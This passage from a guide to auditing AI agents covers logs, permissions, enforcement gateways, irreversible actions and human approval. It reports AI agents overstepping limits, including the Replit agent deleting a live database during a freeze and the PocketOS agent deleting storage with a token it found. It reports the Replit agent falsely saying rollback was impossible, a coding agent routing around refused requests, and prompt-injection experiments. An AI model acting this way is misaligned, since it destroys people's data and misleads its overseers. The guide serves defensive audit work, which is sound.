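One remedy is to have a party outside the harness keep its own record of what the agent did. The auditor then compares the two records in both directions. Looking up the agent's entries in the email gateway's log tests whether the emails were sent, and looking up the gateway's entries in the agent's log tests whether the agent's log is missing any. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, makes the same distinction by treating occurrence and completeness as separate claims. At the retailer, the payment service can keep the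 outside record of refunds, but this works only if the agent has no other way to pay them.

The approval must also cover the arguments that determine what the action does, such as the amount of a refund. Suppose the payment service's list of approvals contains ticket numbers but no amounts. In one case, a team leader approved a refund of $48 for the cracked kettle. In another, she approved $18, but the harness requested $48 and logged that she had approved $48. The payment service's records and the harness's log are the same in both cases. Only the first refund complied with the policy, so the auditor cannot call the claim supported.

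The last condition separates completeness from integrity. A log has integrity if nobody has tampered with its entries. A signature authenticates the entries. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so an outside party that keeps a recent hash can detect later edits. But an email that the agent never logged doesn't affect the signatures or hashes, so the log still passes every check. In one experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain over a harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

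Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than confirming it. If independent records show an action within the claim's scope, and a complete log of grants contains no grant for it, the records prove a violation. AS 2201 similarly notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. However, the standard allows a control to count as effective despite an occasional deviation, while a single exception makes a claim about every email false.

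The weakest assumption is probably that the audited party never records an action the agent did not take. A faulty harness might log a payment that never went through. The press email also depends on this assumption, because the gateway confirmed the delivery, but if other people could use the agent's account, only the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. An auditor should also check whether the parties writing the other logs are independent. In Zhao's example, other teams in the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server. If an administrator on the agent's team can edit the logs from those systems, the logs are no longer independent.

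### When the log lacks a field

Even a complete log may lack the detail a policy depends on. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check from recorded facts. They prove that such a policy is undecidable from a log if a field it requires is missing from all the relevant entries. The proof is short because they define a policy as decidable only if the log contains every field it requires. They concede that the result is not deep, but it has large practical consequences.

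Suppose the retailer's harness logs each refund without its amount. The auditor can't use this log to check the $200 limit on what team leaders may approve, a daily cap on the total refunded, or a rule against refunding more than the customer paid. Logging more refunds in the same way wouldn't help, and later analysis can't recover amounts that left no trace in the log. The retailer would have to get them from the payment service.

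A log can follow a standard and still lack the fields a policy needs. The minimum audit record in the IETF draft includes the agent, the tool, the requested action, the authorization decision and the time. Zhao points out that it omits details such as the recipient. A log could meet this minimum without showing whether any email complied with P-7. It is safer to list the fields that each policy needs and check that the log contains them before the agent goes live.

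Nian and colleagues' definition is stricter than it needs to be for some policies. Suppose the retailer requires one approval for any refund and a second for refunds above $200. A refund with no approval breaks this policy whatever the amount. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) deals with incomplete logs by marking each condition true, false or unknown. Its algorithm checks as much of the policy as it can and returns the remaining conditions, which it checks again when more information arrives. An auditor can do the same by hand, and should settle what the log allows before calling the rest undecidable.

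A log can also have every required field and still be useless or wrong. For *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) took three invented decision records and made 164 versions of them, each with one defect. An automatic format check rejected every version that lacked a required property and accepted the rest. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the limits of the decision were all empty. Brandes proposed further automatic checks, but a false record passes those too. If the harness logs "approved by J. Smith" for a refund she never saw, the auditor can discover this only from evidence outside that log.

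### Rules that turn on meaning

Zhao's method does not settle compliance with policies that depend on what a text means, such as "discloses no identifying information". If the retailer had this policy for its outside translation plugin, the auditor could search November's messages for names, email addresses and order numbers. But a message about "the baker on Mill Street whose kettle caught fire" contains none of these and still identifies someone.

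The problem is older than AI agents. Garg and colleagues studied the 84 clauses of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, that cover the transmission of information. Some conditions in these clauses depend on a judgement that a person has to supply, such as whether a hospital believes a death was suspicious. The researchers estimated that a computer could check every condition in 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24.

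Language models can make such judgements cheaply, but recent results are poor. In *PROBE* (2026), two authors labelled 208 cases under four policies of this kind and disagreed about only one. A language model given the other 207 flagged 159 as violations, and its agreement with their labels was close to chance. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), every automatic evaluator did worse on policy compliance than a rule that always answered "compliant". Their agreement scores ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, compared with 0.688 for the rule.

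People did not do especially well in that second study either. Raw agreement between annotators was 0.65 to 0.74, and their labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes. The near-perfect agreement in *PROBE* came from two people who had worked on the same project, so auditors new to a policy might disagree more. How precisely the policy is written probably matters as much as who applies it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* recommends turning each clause into a condition that can be checked against individual events, and keeping the parts that need interpretation separate.

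A person should decide which rules a fixed procedure can settle and which need judgement. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), language models cannot reliably tell the two apart. Accepting the answers that several models agreed on was 97–99% precise when the models made different mistakes, but only 83% precise on the agent's own rules, where they tended to make the same mistakes.

For the translation plugin, the auditor could claim only that no message in November contained a name, email address or order number from the customer database, and check every message for these. Two people could also independently read a random sample of the messages for anything else that identifies a customer. The auditor would report what they found and how often they disagreed, separately from the verdict on the narrower claim.

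## Write access to production systems

Write access is well suited to a checklist audit because the auditor can answer most questions about it from permission settings and database logs. The auditor asks which live systems the agent can change, under whose identity and within what limits, and then what blocks requests that exceed those limits. The order matters because a limit is hard to judge before the auditor knows what the agent's credential gives it access to.

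### Which live systems can the agent change?

An agent's declared, effective and used permissions rarely match. Its declared permissions are those in its configuration, such as its list of tools. Its effective permissions cover everything it could make happen with the credentials and servers it can reach. Its used permissions are those it exercised in a given period.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The job needs two read-only tools. But if the user connects the assistant with an older type of access token that covers whole repositories, the assistant gains roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them on any repository the user can access.

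The retailer's agent has a less visible version of this problem. Its database plugin offers two write tools that look suitably narrow, `set_order_status` and `set_address`, but both use a credential that can change or delete any row in any table, which engineers first created for maintenance scripts. The agent's effective permission therefore covers the whole database, although its declared permission covers only a few columns. A plugin bug that let ticket text into a database query would be enough to make the wider access usable, as would a new version with a general "run query" tool.

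Willison (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a scenario from the security company General Analysis. A coding assistant accessed a Supabase database with a credential that bypassed row-level security, the rules that limit which rows each user can read or change. Even carefully written rules did not restrict the assistant.

The auditor has to look beyond the agent's configuration to find the effective permissions. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests reconstructing them from active tokens, access-control settings, delegated credentials and cached sessions. For the retailer, the most useful record is the database's list of what the plugin's account may do. The database's log of changes shows which permissions the account has used. If November's log shows only changes to order statuses and addresses, the engineers have good reason to remove the other permissions, although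 they should first check for jobs that run only once a year.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) argues that the gap between permission and assignment is not a configuration mistake, because permissions are coarse and change slowly while assignments are detailed and can change every hour. Organisations have always relied on procedures to cover the difference. The argument is reasonable for agents with broad, shifting jobs on shared systems, but it doesn't help the retailer much, since nothing in customer support requires deleting tables.

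### Under whose identity?

The plugin's credential also determines which account appears in the database log. If the agent and the maintenance scripts share an account, the log can't show which of them changed an order. The agent should have its own account that no person or other program uses, and that account should have a named owner.

The type of credential also matters, and Surapani and colleagues compare several. A static API key works for anyone who has it, so the database can't distinguish the agent from a thief. An OAuth token can limit an agent to sending email but ordinarily doesn't specify the recipient or the task. A workload identity proves which program is running and can expire quickly, but it doesn't show whom the program is acting for. The retailer could combine a short-lived workload identity with a ticket number on every write.

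The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), which reports the survey that ISACA cited, found that 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. Oasis Security, which sells software for managing such identities, commissioned the survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the results. The exact percentage therefore deserves some caution, and an organisation without a written policy may still control its credentials well.

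The same survey found that 24% of organisations took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible leak. At the retailer, about 200 writes happen in a day. A newer survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and another vendor, Aembit, found that more than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that the survey had 228 respondents and that 67% of their organisations used agents to automate tasks.

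### Within what limits?

The common answer "We follow least privilege" is hard to check because a task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Two sets may each be sufficient, with neither containing the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to services such as email and files, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's equivalent. Privilege levels don't solve the problem, since Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that allows 355 operations and one that allows 11. The auditor should ask for the list of operations.

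The retailer needs more than a list of permitted operations, because an agent allowed to change order statuses could change the status of the wrong customer's order. The limits must also cover the arguments, so that the agent can only change orders belonging to the customer who opened the ticket, and can only set a status from a fixed list. A cap of 400 writes a day, twice the usual number, would limit the damage from an agent stuck in a loop.

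Permissions should also end when the agent no longer needs them. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message. They count the unneeded permissions it holds at each step. If the agent has all three permissions throughout, it has two too many at every step, or six in total. If it receives each one when first needed and then keeps it, the total is three. If each permission instead expires after its step, the total is zero.

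They also ran a small experiment with the model Qwen2 7B in a simulated mail system. After the agent had sent a legitimate email, it encountered a planted instruction to send another to an outside address. The second email went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The agent finished its proper task every time. But the researchers had specified in advance which permission each step needed, and a real system would have to determine this during the task.

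### What blocks a call outside the limits?

An enforcement point is a component outside the model that allows or blocks a tool call. At the retailer, it could be a gateway between the harness and the database. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle has received her refund and the agent must now update order 48213, but the model swaps two digits and generates a call to mark order 48231 as "refunded".

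1. The harness sends the request to the gateway with the ticket number, which it takes from the ticket queue and which the model can't alter.
2. The gateway checks the harness's token and confirms that it is valid and belongs to the support agent.
3. It checks the operation. The agent may change order statuses, so the request passes.
4. It looks up the ticket in the queue and the order in the database, and finds that they belong to different customers.
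5. It refuses the request, so no change reaches the database. It records the agent, ticket, order, requested status, rule and time.
6. The harness passes the error to the model, which can try again with the right number.

The gateway would also have refused the request if the wrong number had come from a malicious courier's note. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant that reads a meeting invitation containing a request for the user's salary details. The enforcement point blocks the resulting calls because they fall outside the task the user delegated, so nothing has to recognise the text as an attack. A gateway can't catch every mistake. It would have allowed the request if the model had wrongly marked the right order as "delivered".

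Surapani and colleagues compare six locations for the check and find a trade-off. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one close to the data is harder to bypass but often receives only a credential. The retailer needs both its gateway and the database's own permissions. The gateway has ticket information, but a script that connects directly to the database bypasses it. The permissions apply to every connection that uses the account, but the database has no ticket information. For agents that run code, *Permission Denied* (2026) describes limits that the operating system enforces on every process, including any the agent starts.

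Buyers can't assume that a commercial agent has such controls. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five agents and found that deterministic enforcement, in which fixed rules decide each request, was nearly absent.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

The retailer could instead write in the agent's instructions, "Only change orders that belong to the customer on the ticket." The model would usually comply, but it also reads tickets, courier notes and error messages, any of which may lead it to break the rule, and no other component would then stop the request. An instruction also leaves the auditor no record of which calls were allowed or refused.

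Experiments show that errors alone can change a model's choice of tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Every tool could complete the task, but three had more privilege than necessary, and the other three could fail with temporary errors. Six of the models used a high-privilege tool too early in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, but more often as errors accumulated. It chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

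Instructions do help. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same tasks, told them to prefer the least privilege, and labelled each tool with its privilege level. In the best result, the share of tasks completed without a high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, so almost half still did not meet that standard. Newer models may do much better, but the auditor would still be reporting a success rate, whereas a database rejects every deletion attempted from an account without permission to delete rows.

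Using a second model to check the first has a similar weakness. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for a classifier that reviews an agent's actions before they run. The classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

Even a proper enforcement point can rely on what the model writes, as in the earlier case of a refund labelled a "goodwill credit". The retailer's gateway might allow changes to another customer's order if the request gives "merging duplicate accounts" as the reason. If the model fills in the reason, it can trigger the exception by mistake or by following instructions in a ticket. The gateway should take the reason from a field that only staff can edit.

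### Answers, records and tests

The figures in this table are the retailer's. The auditor runs the tests in a copy of the system that contains no real customer data.

| Question | Answer that fails | Answer that passes | Record that settles it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which live systems can the agent change? | "Only orders and addresses", based on the plugin's description | A list of tables and columns that matches the account's permissions in the database | The permissions exported from the live database | Use the agent's credential to delete a row from another table |
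| Under whose identity? | "It uses the engineers' account" | Its own account, with a named owner and a short-lived credential | The register of accounts and the database's connection log | Revoke the credential during a run and see whether the next write fails |
| Within what limits? | "We follow least privilege" | Two operations, only for the ticket's customer, up to 400 writes a day | The gateway's rules and their change history | Request a change to another customer's order, then to the right one |
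| What blocks a call outside them? | "The agent's instructions forbid it" | The gateway refuses it, and the database account lacks permissions the job doesn't need | The gateway's decisions, matched against the database's log of changes | Send a forbidden write straight to the gateway, then to the database |
| Does any check rely on the model's account of its intent? | "The agent gives a reason for every change" | The gateway takes the customer and the reason from the ticket queue | The gateway's rules, including the source of each value | Repeat a forbidden write with every reason the tool accepts |

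The auditor should send the forbidden writes directly instead of asking the agent to make them, because if the model declined, the gateway would go untested. The auditor should also send the permitted write in the third row, because a gateway that refused everything would pass the tests of forbidden writes. The copy must have the same permissions as the live system, so the auditor should export both permission lists and compare them.

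### Automatic checks for excessive permissions

Software can scan an agent's configuration for permissions the agent doesn't need, but the *CatchBench* results mentioned earlier suggest limits to how far an auditor can rely on such a scan. On 1,187 configurations, the five-rule scanner that Zhao and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 0.654, while flagging every permission scored 0.601.

F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision (the share of flags that are correct) and R is recall (the share of excessive permissions that the method flags). Flagging every permission gives perfect recall but poor precision. The scanner had better precision and a recall of 0.910.

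Applied to the scores, the formula implies that about 430 of every 1,000 permissions were excessive, so flagging all 1,000 would produce 570 false alarms. The scanner would flag about 767, of which 391 would be correct and 376 would be false alarms. An engineer would have 233 fewer permissions to review, but the scanner would miss 39 excessive ones.

The overall score also hides large differences between sources, which Zhao lists separately.

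| Source | Basis for calling a permission excessive | F1, flagging everything | F1, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n (workflow templates) | Two language models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| CrewAI (agent configurations) | Two language models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| MCP servers | Two language models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| SWE-agent (coding agent) | The agent didn't use it in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
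| InjecAgent (security benchmark) | It belonged to one of the benchmark's attacker tools | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| Synthetic configurations | The researchers had added it | 0.763 | 0.842 |

On two sources, the scanner did slightly worse than flagging everything would have. Its best score came from InjecAgent, where the answers could be inferred from the order of the tools. Zhao and colleagues regard only the n8n and CrewAI results as evidence about the methods, and the labeling models agreed with each other least on those two sources. On the configurations that both assessed, a separate language model scored 0.695 overall, against 0.648 for the scanner.

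An auditor can use this kind of scan to decide which permissions to ask about first, but shouldn't accept a clean scan as a pass. The scanner also checks only what the configuration declares. It would miss the risk in the retailer's `set_order_status`, because the maintenance credential's permissions are stored in the database.

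## Irreversible actions and human approval

Permissions and gateways keep the retailer's agent away from records it has no reason to change, but the agent can still make a bad change within its limits. If staff can undo the change in time, the mistake does little harm. If they can't, the action has to be stopped beforehand, usually by requiring a person to approve it. The auditor should find out which actions staff can undo in practice, and whether the people who approve the others catch bad requests.

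### What staff can restore, how fast and at what loss

The auditor should ask what can be restored, who can restore it, how long that takes and what stays lost. "Can you reverse it?" is too vague, because most actions are partly reversible. The answers for four actions on the retailer's systems might be as follows.

| Action | What someone can restore | Who can do it | How long it takes | What stays lost |
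|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an order status or address | The old value, if the database keeps a history | Any support worker | Minutes | Whatever happened because of the wrong value, such as a misdirected parcel |
| Paying a refund | The money | The payments team until the evening's payment run, then only the customer | Minutes before the run, weeks after it | Any money the customer doesn't return |
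| Sending an email | Nothing, although staff can send a correction | Nobody | Never | Control of whatever the email disclosed |
| Deleting a backup | The data, if another copy exists | Engineers or the hosting company | Hours or days | Everything since the newest surviving copy |

These correction times are counted from when someone notices the mistake, so a wrong status that nobody notices for three weeks stays wrong for those three weeks plus the few minutes it takes to correct.

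IMDA lists permanent deletions, payments and outgoing messages as examples of irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. Its framework also describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of IT ticket before letting an agent handle any. Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now resolves the 60% of tickets that are low-severity and fully reversible, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a selection of them every two weeks. An engineer approves the agent's proposed fix for another 30%. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include permission changes and releases of new software to live systems.

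The retailer could treat its agent's actions the same way. Staff could correct database edits afterwards, a person would approve refunds and sensitive emails, and the agent would have no permission to delete backups.

### Five controls and how they fail

Delayed execution puts an action in a queue, where someone can cancel it before it takes effect. The retailer could hold refunds until the evening and emails for ten minutes. The delay only helps if someone checks the queue in time, so a ten-minute delay at 3 a.m. is unlikely to help. The delay also has to apply to every route by which the agent could take the action.

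Soft deletion hides a record and keeps it for a set period instead of erasing it. It doesn't protect values that the agent overwrites, so the customer database also needs a history of old values. Soft deletion also fails if the agent's credential lets it permanently erase the hidden records.

Spending and volume limits restrict how much damage a run of bad actions can do. A $200 limit per refund does little if the agent can pay the same customer five times, so the payment service should also limit the total per customer and per day. Limiting the number of requests doesn't protect against a single destructive one. For example, the cap of 400 writes a day suggested earlier would allow a command that deletes a whole table.

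Backups have to be kept out of the agent's reach, in a separate account with a credential the agent cannot read. Even then, a backup may be months old or incomplete, and engineers may discover this only when they need to restore from it.

To test whether a backup can be restored, an engineer restores the latest one to an empty server, times the work and compares the result with the live database. This rehearsal can be misleading if it uses only a small sample of the data, or if the engineer has a password that nobody on the night shift has.

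"We take nightly backups" is therefore a failing answer. A passing answer would be: "On 12 November an engineer who didn't write the procedure restored the whole customer database from the separate backup account in 2 hours 40 minutes. We lost the changes made since 2 a.m. Support can work without the database for four hours." The auditor can check the times in the backup account's log and repeat the test. The agent makes about 200 writes a day, so the retailer should also show how it would recover those made since the last backup, perhaps from the gateway's record of requests.

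### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, which hosts apps and provides an agent to write them. He had worked with the agent for nine days, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The project was also under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems.

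The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked at empty query results and violated his instructions. An auditor should check this account, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted.

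The agent's statements about recovery show why. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent told him Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of his database. He then tried the rollback, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollback as including database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could restore.

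Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that he said the company had backups. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. The separation matters most because it removes the agent's access to live databases whatever the model does. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account.

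### PocketOS, April 2026

The PocketOS deletion described earlier is unusually well documented because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and gives the customer's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, which PocketOS had created only to manage web domains.

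The latest backups were deleted along with the database, so PocketOS restored one that was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

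Railway could recover the data. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company kept separate disaster backups off-site. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and quoted Crane's announcement of 27 April. This was too late for Saturday's bookings, so an action can be irreversible within the time that matters even if the data are eventually recovered.

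Railway already had a suitable control, but only in its dashboard, where anyone who deleted a volume had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent used Railway's programming interface (API), where deletions took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Crane writes that Railway's tokens all had full access, whereas Abdelwahab writes that narrower types existed but the process of creating a token didn't make the choice clear. An auditor wouldn't need to settle this disagreement, because the finding is that the token the agent used could delete live storage.

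Each weakness in the two cases corresponds to a question that an auditor could have asked beforehand.

| Weakness | Question that would have exposed it | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: an agent doing development work could change the live database | Which databases can the agent's development credential write to? | Try a harmless write to a test record in the live database |
| Replit: the freeze did not block the agent's commands | What refuses a change during a freeze? | Send a change directly to a frozen test copy |
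| Replit: the user relied on the agent's account of rollback | When did a person last restore this database, and how long did it take? | Read the restoration record, then repeat the test |
| PocketOS: a token for web domains could delete storage | Which credentials can the agent find, and what can each one delete? | Search the files it can read and list each token's permissions |
| PocketOS: the delay covered only one route | Does the delay apply to every way of deleting data? | Delete a test volume through the API |
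| PocketOS: the latest backups shared a volume with the data | Which backups would survive, and how old is the newest? | Delete a test volume and restore from what remains |

The answers to the first, second and fourth questions would also have shown that both users relied on instructions. Lemkin had told the agent not to act without permission, and PocketOS had project rules against destructive commands. Neither arrangement blocked the command until a person approved it.

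### How well do people review requests?

Restoring data can't unsend an email, so the retailer needs someone to judge actions like this before the agent takes them. If that person approves everything, the agent is in effect acting alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposed format for documenting what a firm's agents can do, makes this point about approvals that are only a formality.

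Many reviewers admit to paying limited attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figures could well be worse. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

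Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. An approval rate means little unless we know how many requests were bad. If 98% of the retailer's refund requests are legitimate, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of them.

Experiments with known bad requests are more informative. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these overreaching actions. That figure isn't purely an error rate, since some people may have wanted the extra help. For example, 88.2% of them let the agent call the airport to confirm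 a flight.

Part of the problem is that approval prompts don't always show the reviewer what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

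Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a better approval prompt helps. In one scenario, the user told the agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four prompts to judge six bad requests and six legitimate ones.

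| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

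Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, the last prompt did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests. Half of all the requests they saw were bad, and someone who sees one bad refund in fifty may be less alert.

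Better prompts would take the retailer little extra time. At the median times in the experiment, reviewing 400 refunds a month would take about 3.7 hours with the prompt organised around consequences, compared with 1.8 hours with the short description. The refund prompt should show the order, the price paid, earlier refunds, the courier's note and when the payment becomes final. The payment service and the courier should supply these facts, because a summary by the model could repeat the mistake that led to the request. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend that prompts show whether anyone can undo the action.

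Reviewers may like a display that doesn't help them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants using a new interface found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The retailer therefore can't rely on its team leaders' opinion of the refund screen.

More approvals can also make review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and finds that safety is highest when only some actions go to a person, because each extra request makes careless approval more likely. Reviewing all 6,000 of the retailer's monthly database writes would take about 55 hours at 33 seconds each, and most are trivial edits that staff can correct later. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common alternative, in which fixed rules block some actions and allow others according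 to their reversibility and impact, and a person reviews only the rest.

### Auditing the reviewers

IMDA advises organisations to audit human oversight regularly, including how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they decide. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. If most team leaders take 30 seconds to decide and one takes three seconds, the auditor should ask whether that person opens the order at all.

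These measures are useful warnings, but they don't show whether reviewers reject the right requests. Suppose team leaders rejected 20 of November's 400 proposed refunds (5%), and eight of the 400 were bad. Those 20 could include all eight bad requests or none.

The auditor should also look at the conditions under which people review the agent's actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and keeping oversight separate from anyone who benefits when the agent's output is approved. For example, a team leader with a target for closing tickets quickly has a reason to approve refunds. IMDA recommends that the system deny the action by default when reviewers are unreachable, and the auditor can test this by leaving a request unanswered.

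A rejection should also prevent the agent from getting the same result another way. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. At the retailer, the auditor could reject a $48 refund and check whether the agent can still give the same customer two $24 credits.

### Planting bad requests

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch bad requests is to send them some test requests that should be rejected. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls this habituation testing. The test requests contain errors that matter, but the system stops them from taking effect even if the reviewer approves them.

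At the retailer, the auditor prepares 20 bad refund requests. Some exceed the price the customer paid, some repeat an earlier refund, and others claim damage that the courier's note contradicts. The payment service has a list of their ticket numbers and blocks the payments. The team leaders know that tests happen but not when. The auditor spreads the requests over four months, because 20 in one week would put reviewers on alert.

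The reviewers stop 10 of the 20 requests, so the estimated detection rate is 50%. With so few requests, the estimate is imprecise, and an exact 95% interval runs from about 27% to 73%. If the true rate were 27%, reviewers would stop 10 or more out of 20 about one time in 40, and if it were 73%, they would stop 10 or fewer about as rarely.

The retailer can use this to estimate how many bad refunds get through. If 2% of its 400 monthly refund requests are bad, about four of those eight would pass. At the ends of the interval, the average would be about two or six. The 2% is also an assumption, which the retailer could check by having someone re-examine a random sample of past requests.

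Whether four a month is acceptable depends on the other controls. If team leaders can approve at most $200 per refund, four bad refunds cost no more than $800, which the retailer might tolerate. There is no such limit for emails that disclose customers' details, and a 50% detection rate would be a poor result for them.

The retailer should plant enough bad requests to show whether reviewers meet its pass mark. Twenty are too few to show that reviewers stop 90% of bad requests, because even if they stopped all 20, the interval would run from about 83% to 100%. If they stopped 40 of 80, the interval would be about 39% to 61%. The auditor should also count how many genuine refund requests the reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything would stop every planted request.

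Another weakness of the test is that the auditor can plant only mistakes that someone has thought of, and the real ones may be harder to spot. Past refunds that turned out to be wrong are a good source of realistic examples.

### One action at a time, or a batch?

The retailer could have a team leader approve a list of 20 small refunds at the end of each day instead of asking about each refund. This would reduce 400 decisions a month to about 20. For the same 3.7 hours of work, the team leader could spend 11 minutes on each list. They could also see patterns that don't show in individual requests, such as three refunds to the same card.

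The disadvantage is that one careless click approves everything on the list. If 2% of requests are bad, about one list in three will contain a bad one. The list therefore needs limits, such as $50 per refund and $1,000 in total. The approval should cover the exact order numbers, amounts and cards, and the payment service should refuse anything added or changed afterwards. A "yes" in the agent's own chat window would not be enough, because a confirmation there is not a grant.

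IMDA's framework describes a payroll system at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, that works on a similar principle. The human resources director approves each monthly run by issuing the agent a credential for that run only. The credential specifies which employee records the agent can use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total for the combined bank transfer. Secure hardware outside the agent blocks any action that exceeds these limits.

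A standing rule without such limits may be weaker than individual approval. In Yan's experiment, one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but this group blocked fewer of the agent's unrequested actions than people who reviewed every action individually. When unrequested actions reached the rule-setting group as prompts, they approved two-thirds of them. "Never" rules blocked every action they covered. The comparison is imperfect because Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, but it suggests that rules set in advance work best when they don't leave the decision to a later prompt.

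Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested approval of a fixed list, so the retailer would have to run its own test with planted requests to compare it with individual approval. It would need more than 20 requests for each method, because if reviewers stopped 10 of 20 individually and 14 of 20 in lists, the intervals would be about 27% to 73% and 46% to 88%, which overlap too much to show that lists are better.

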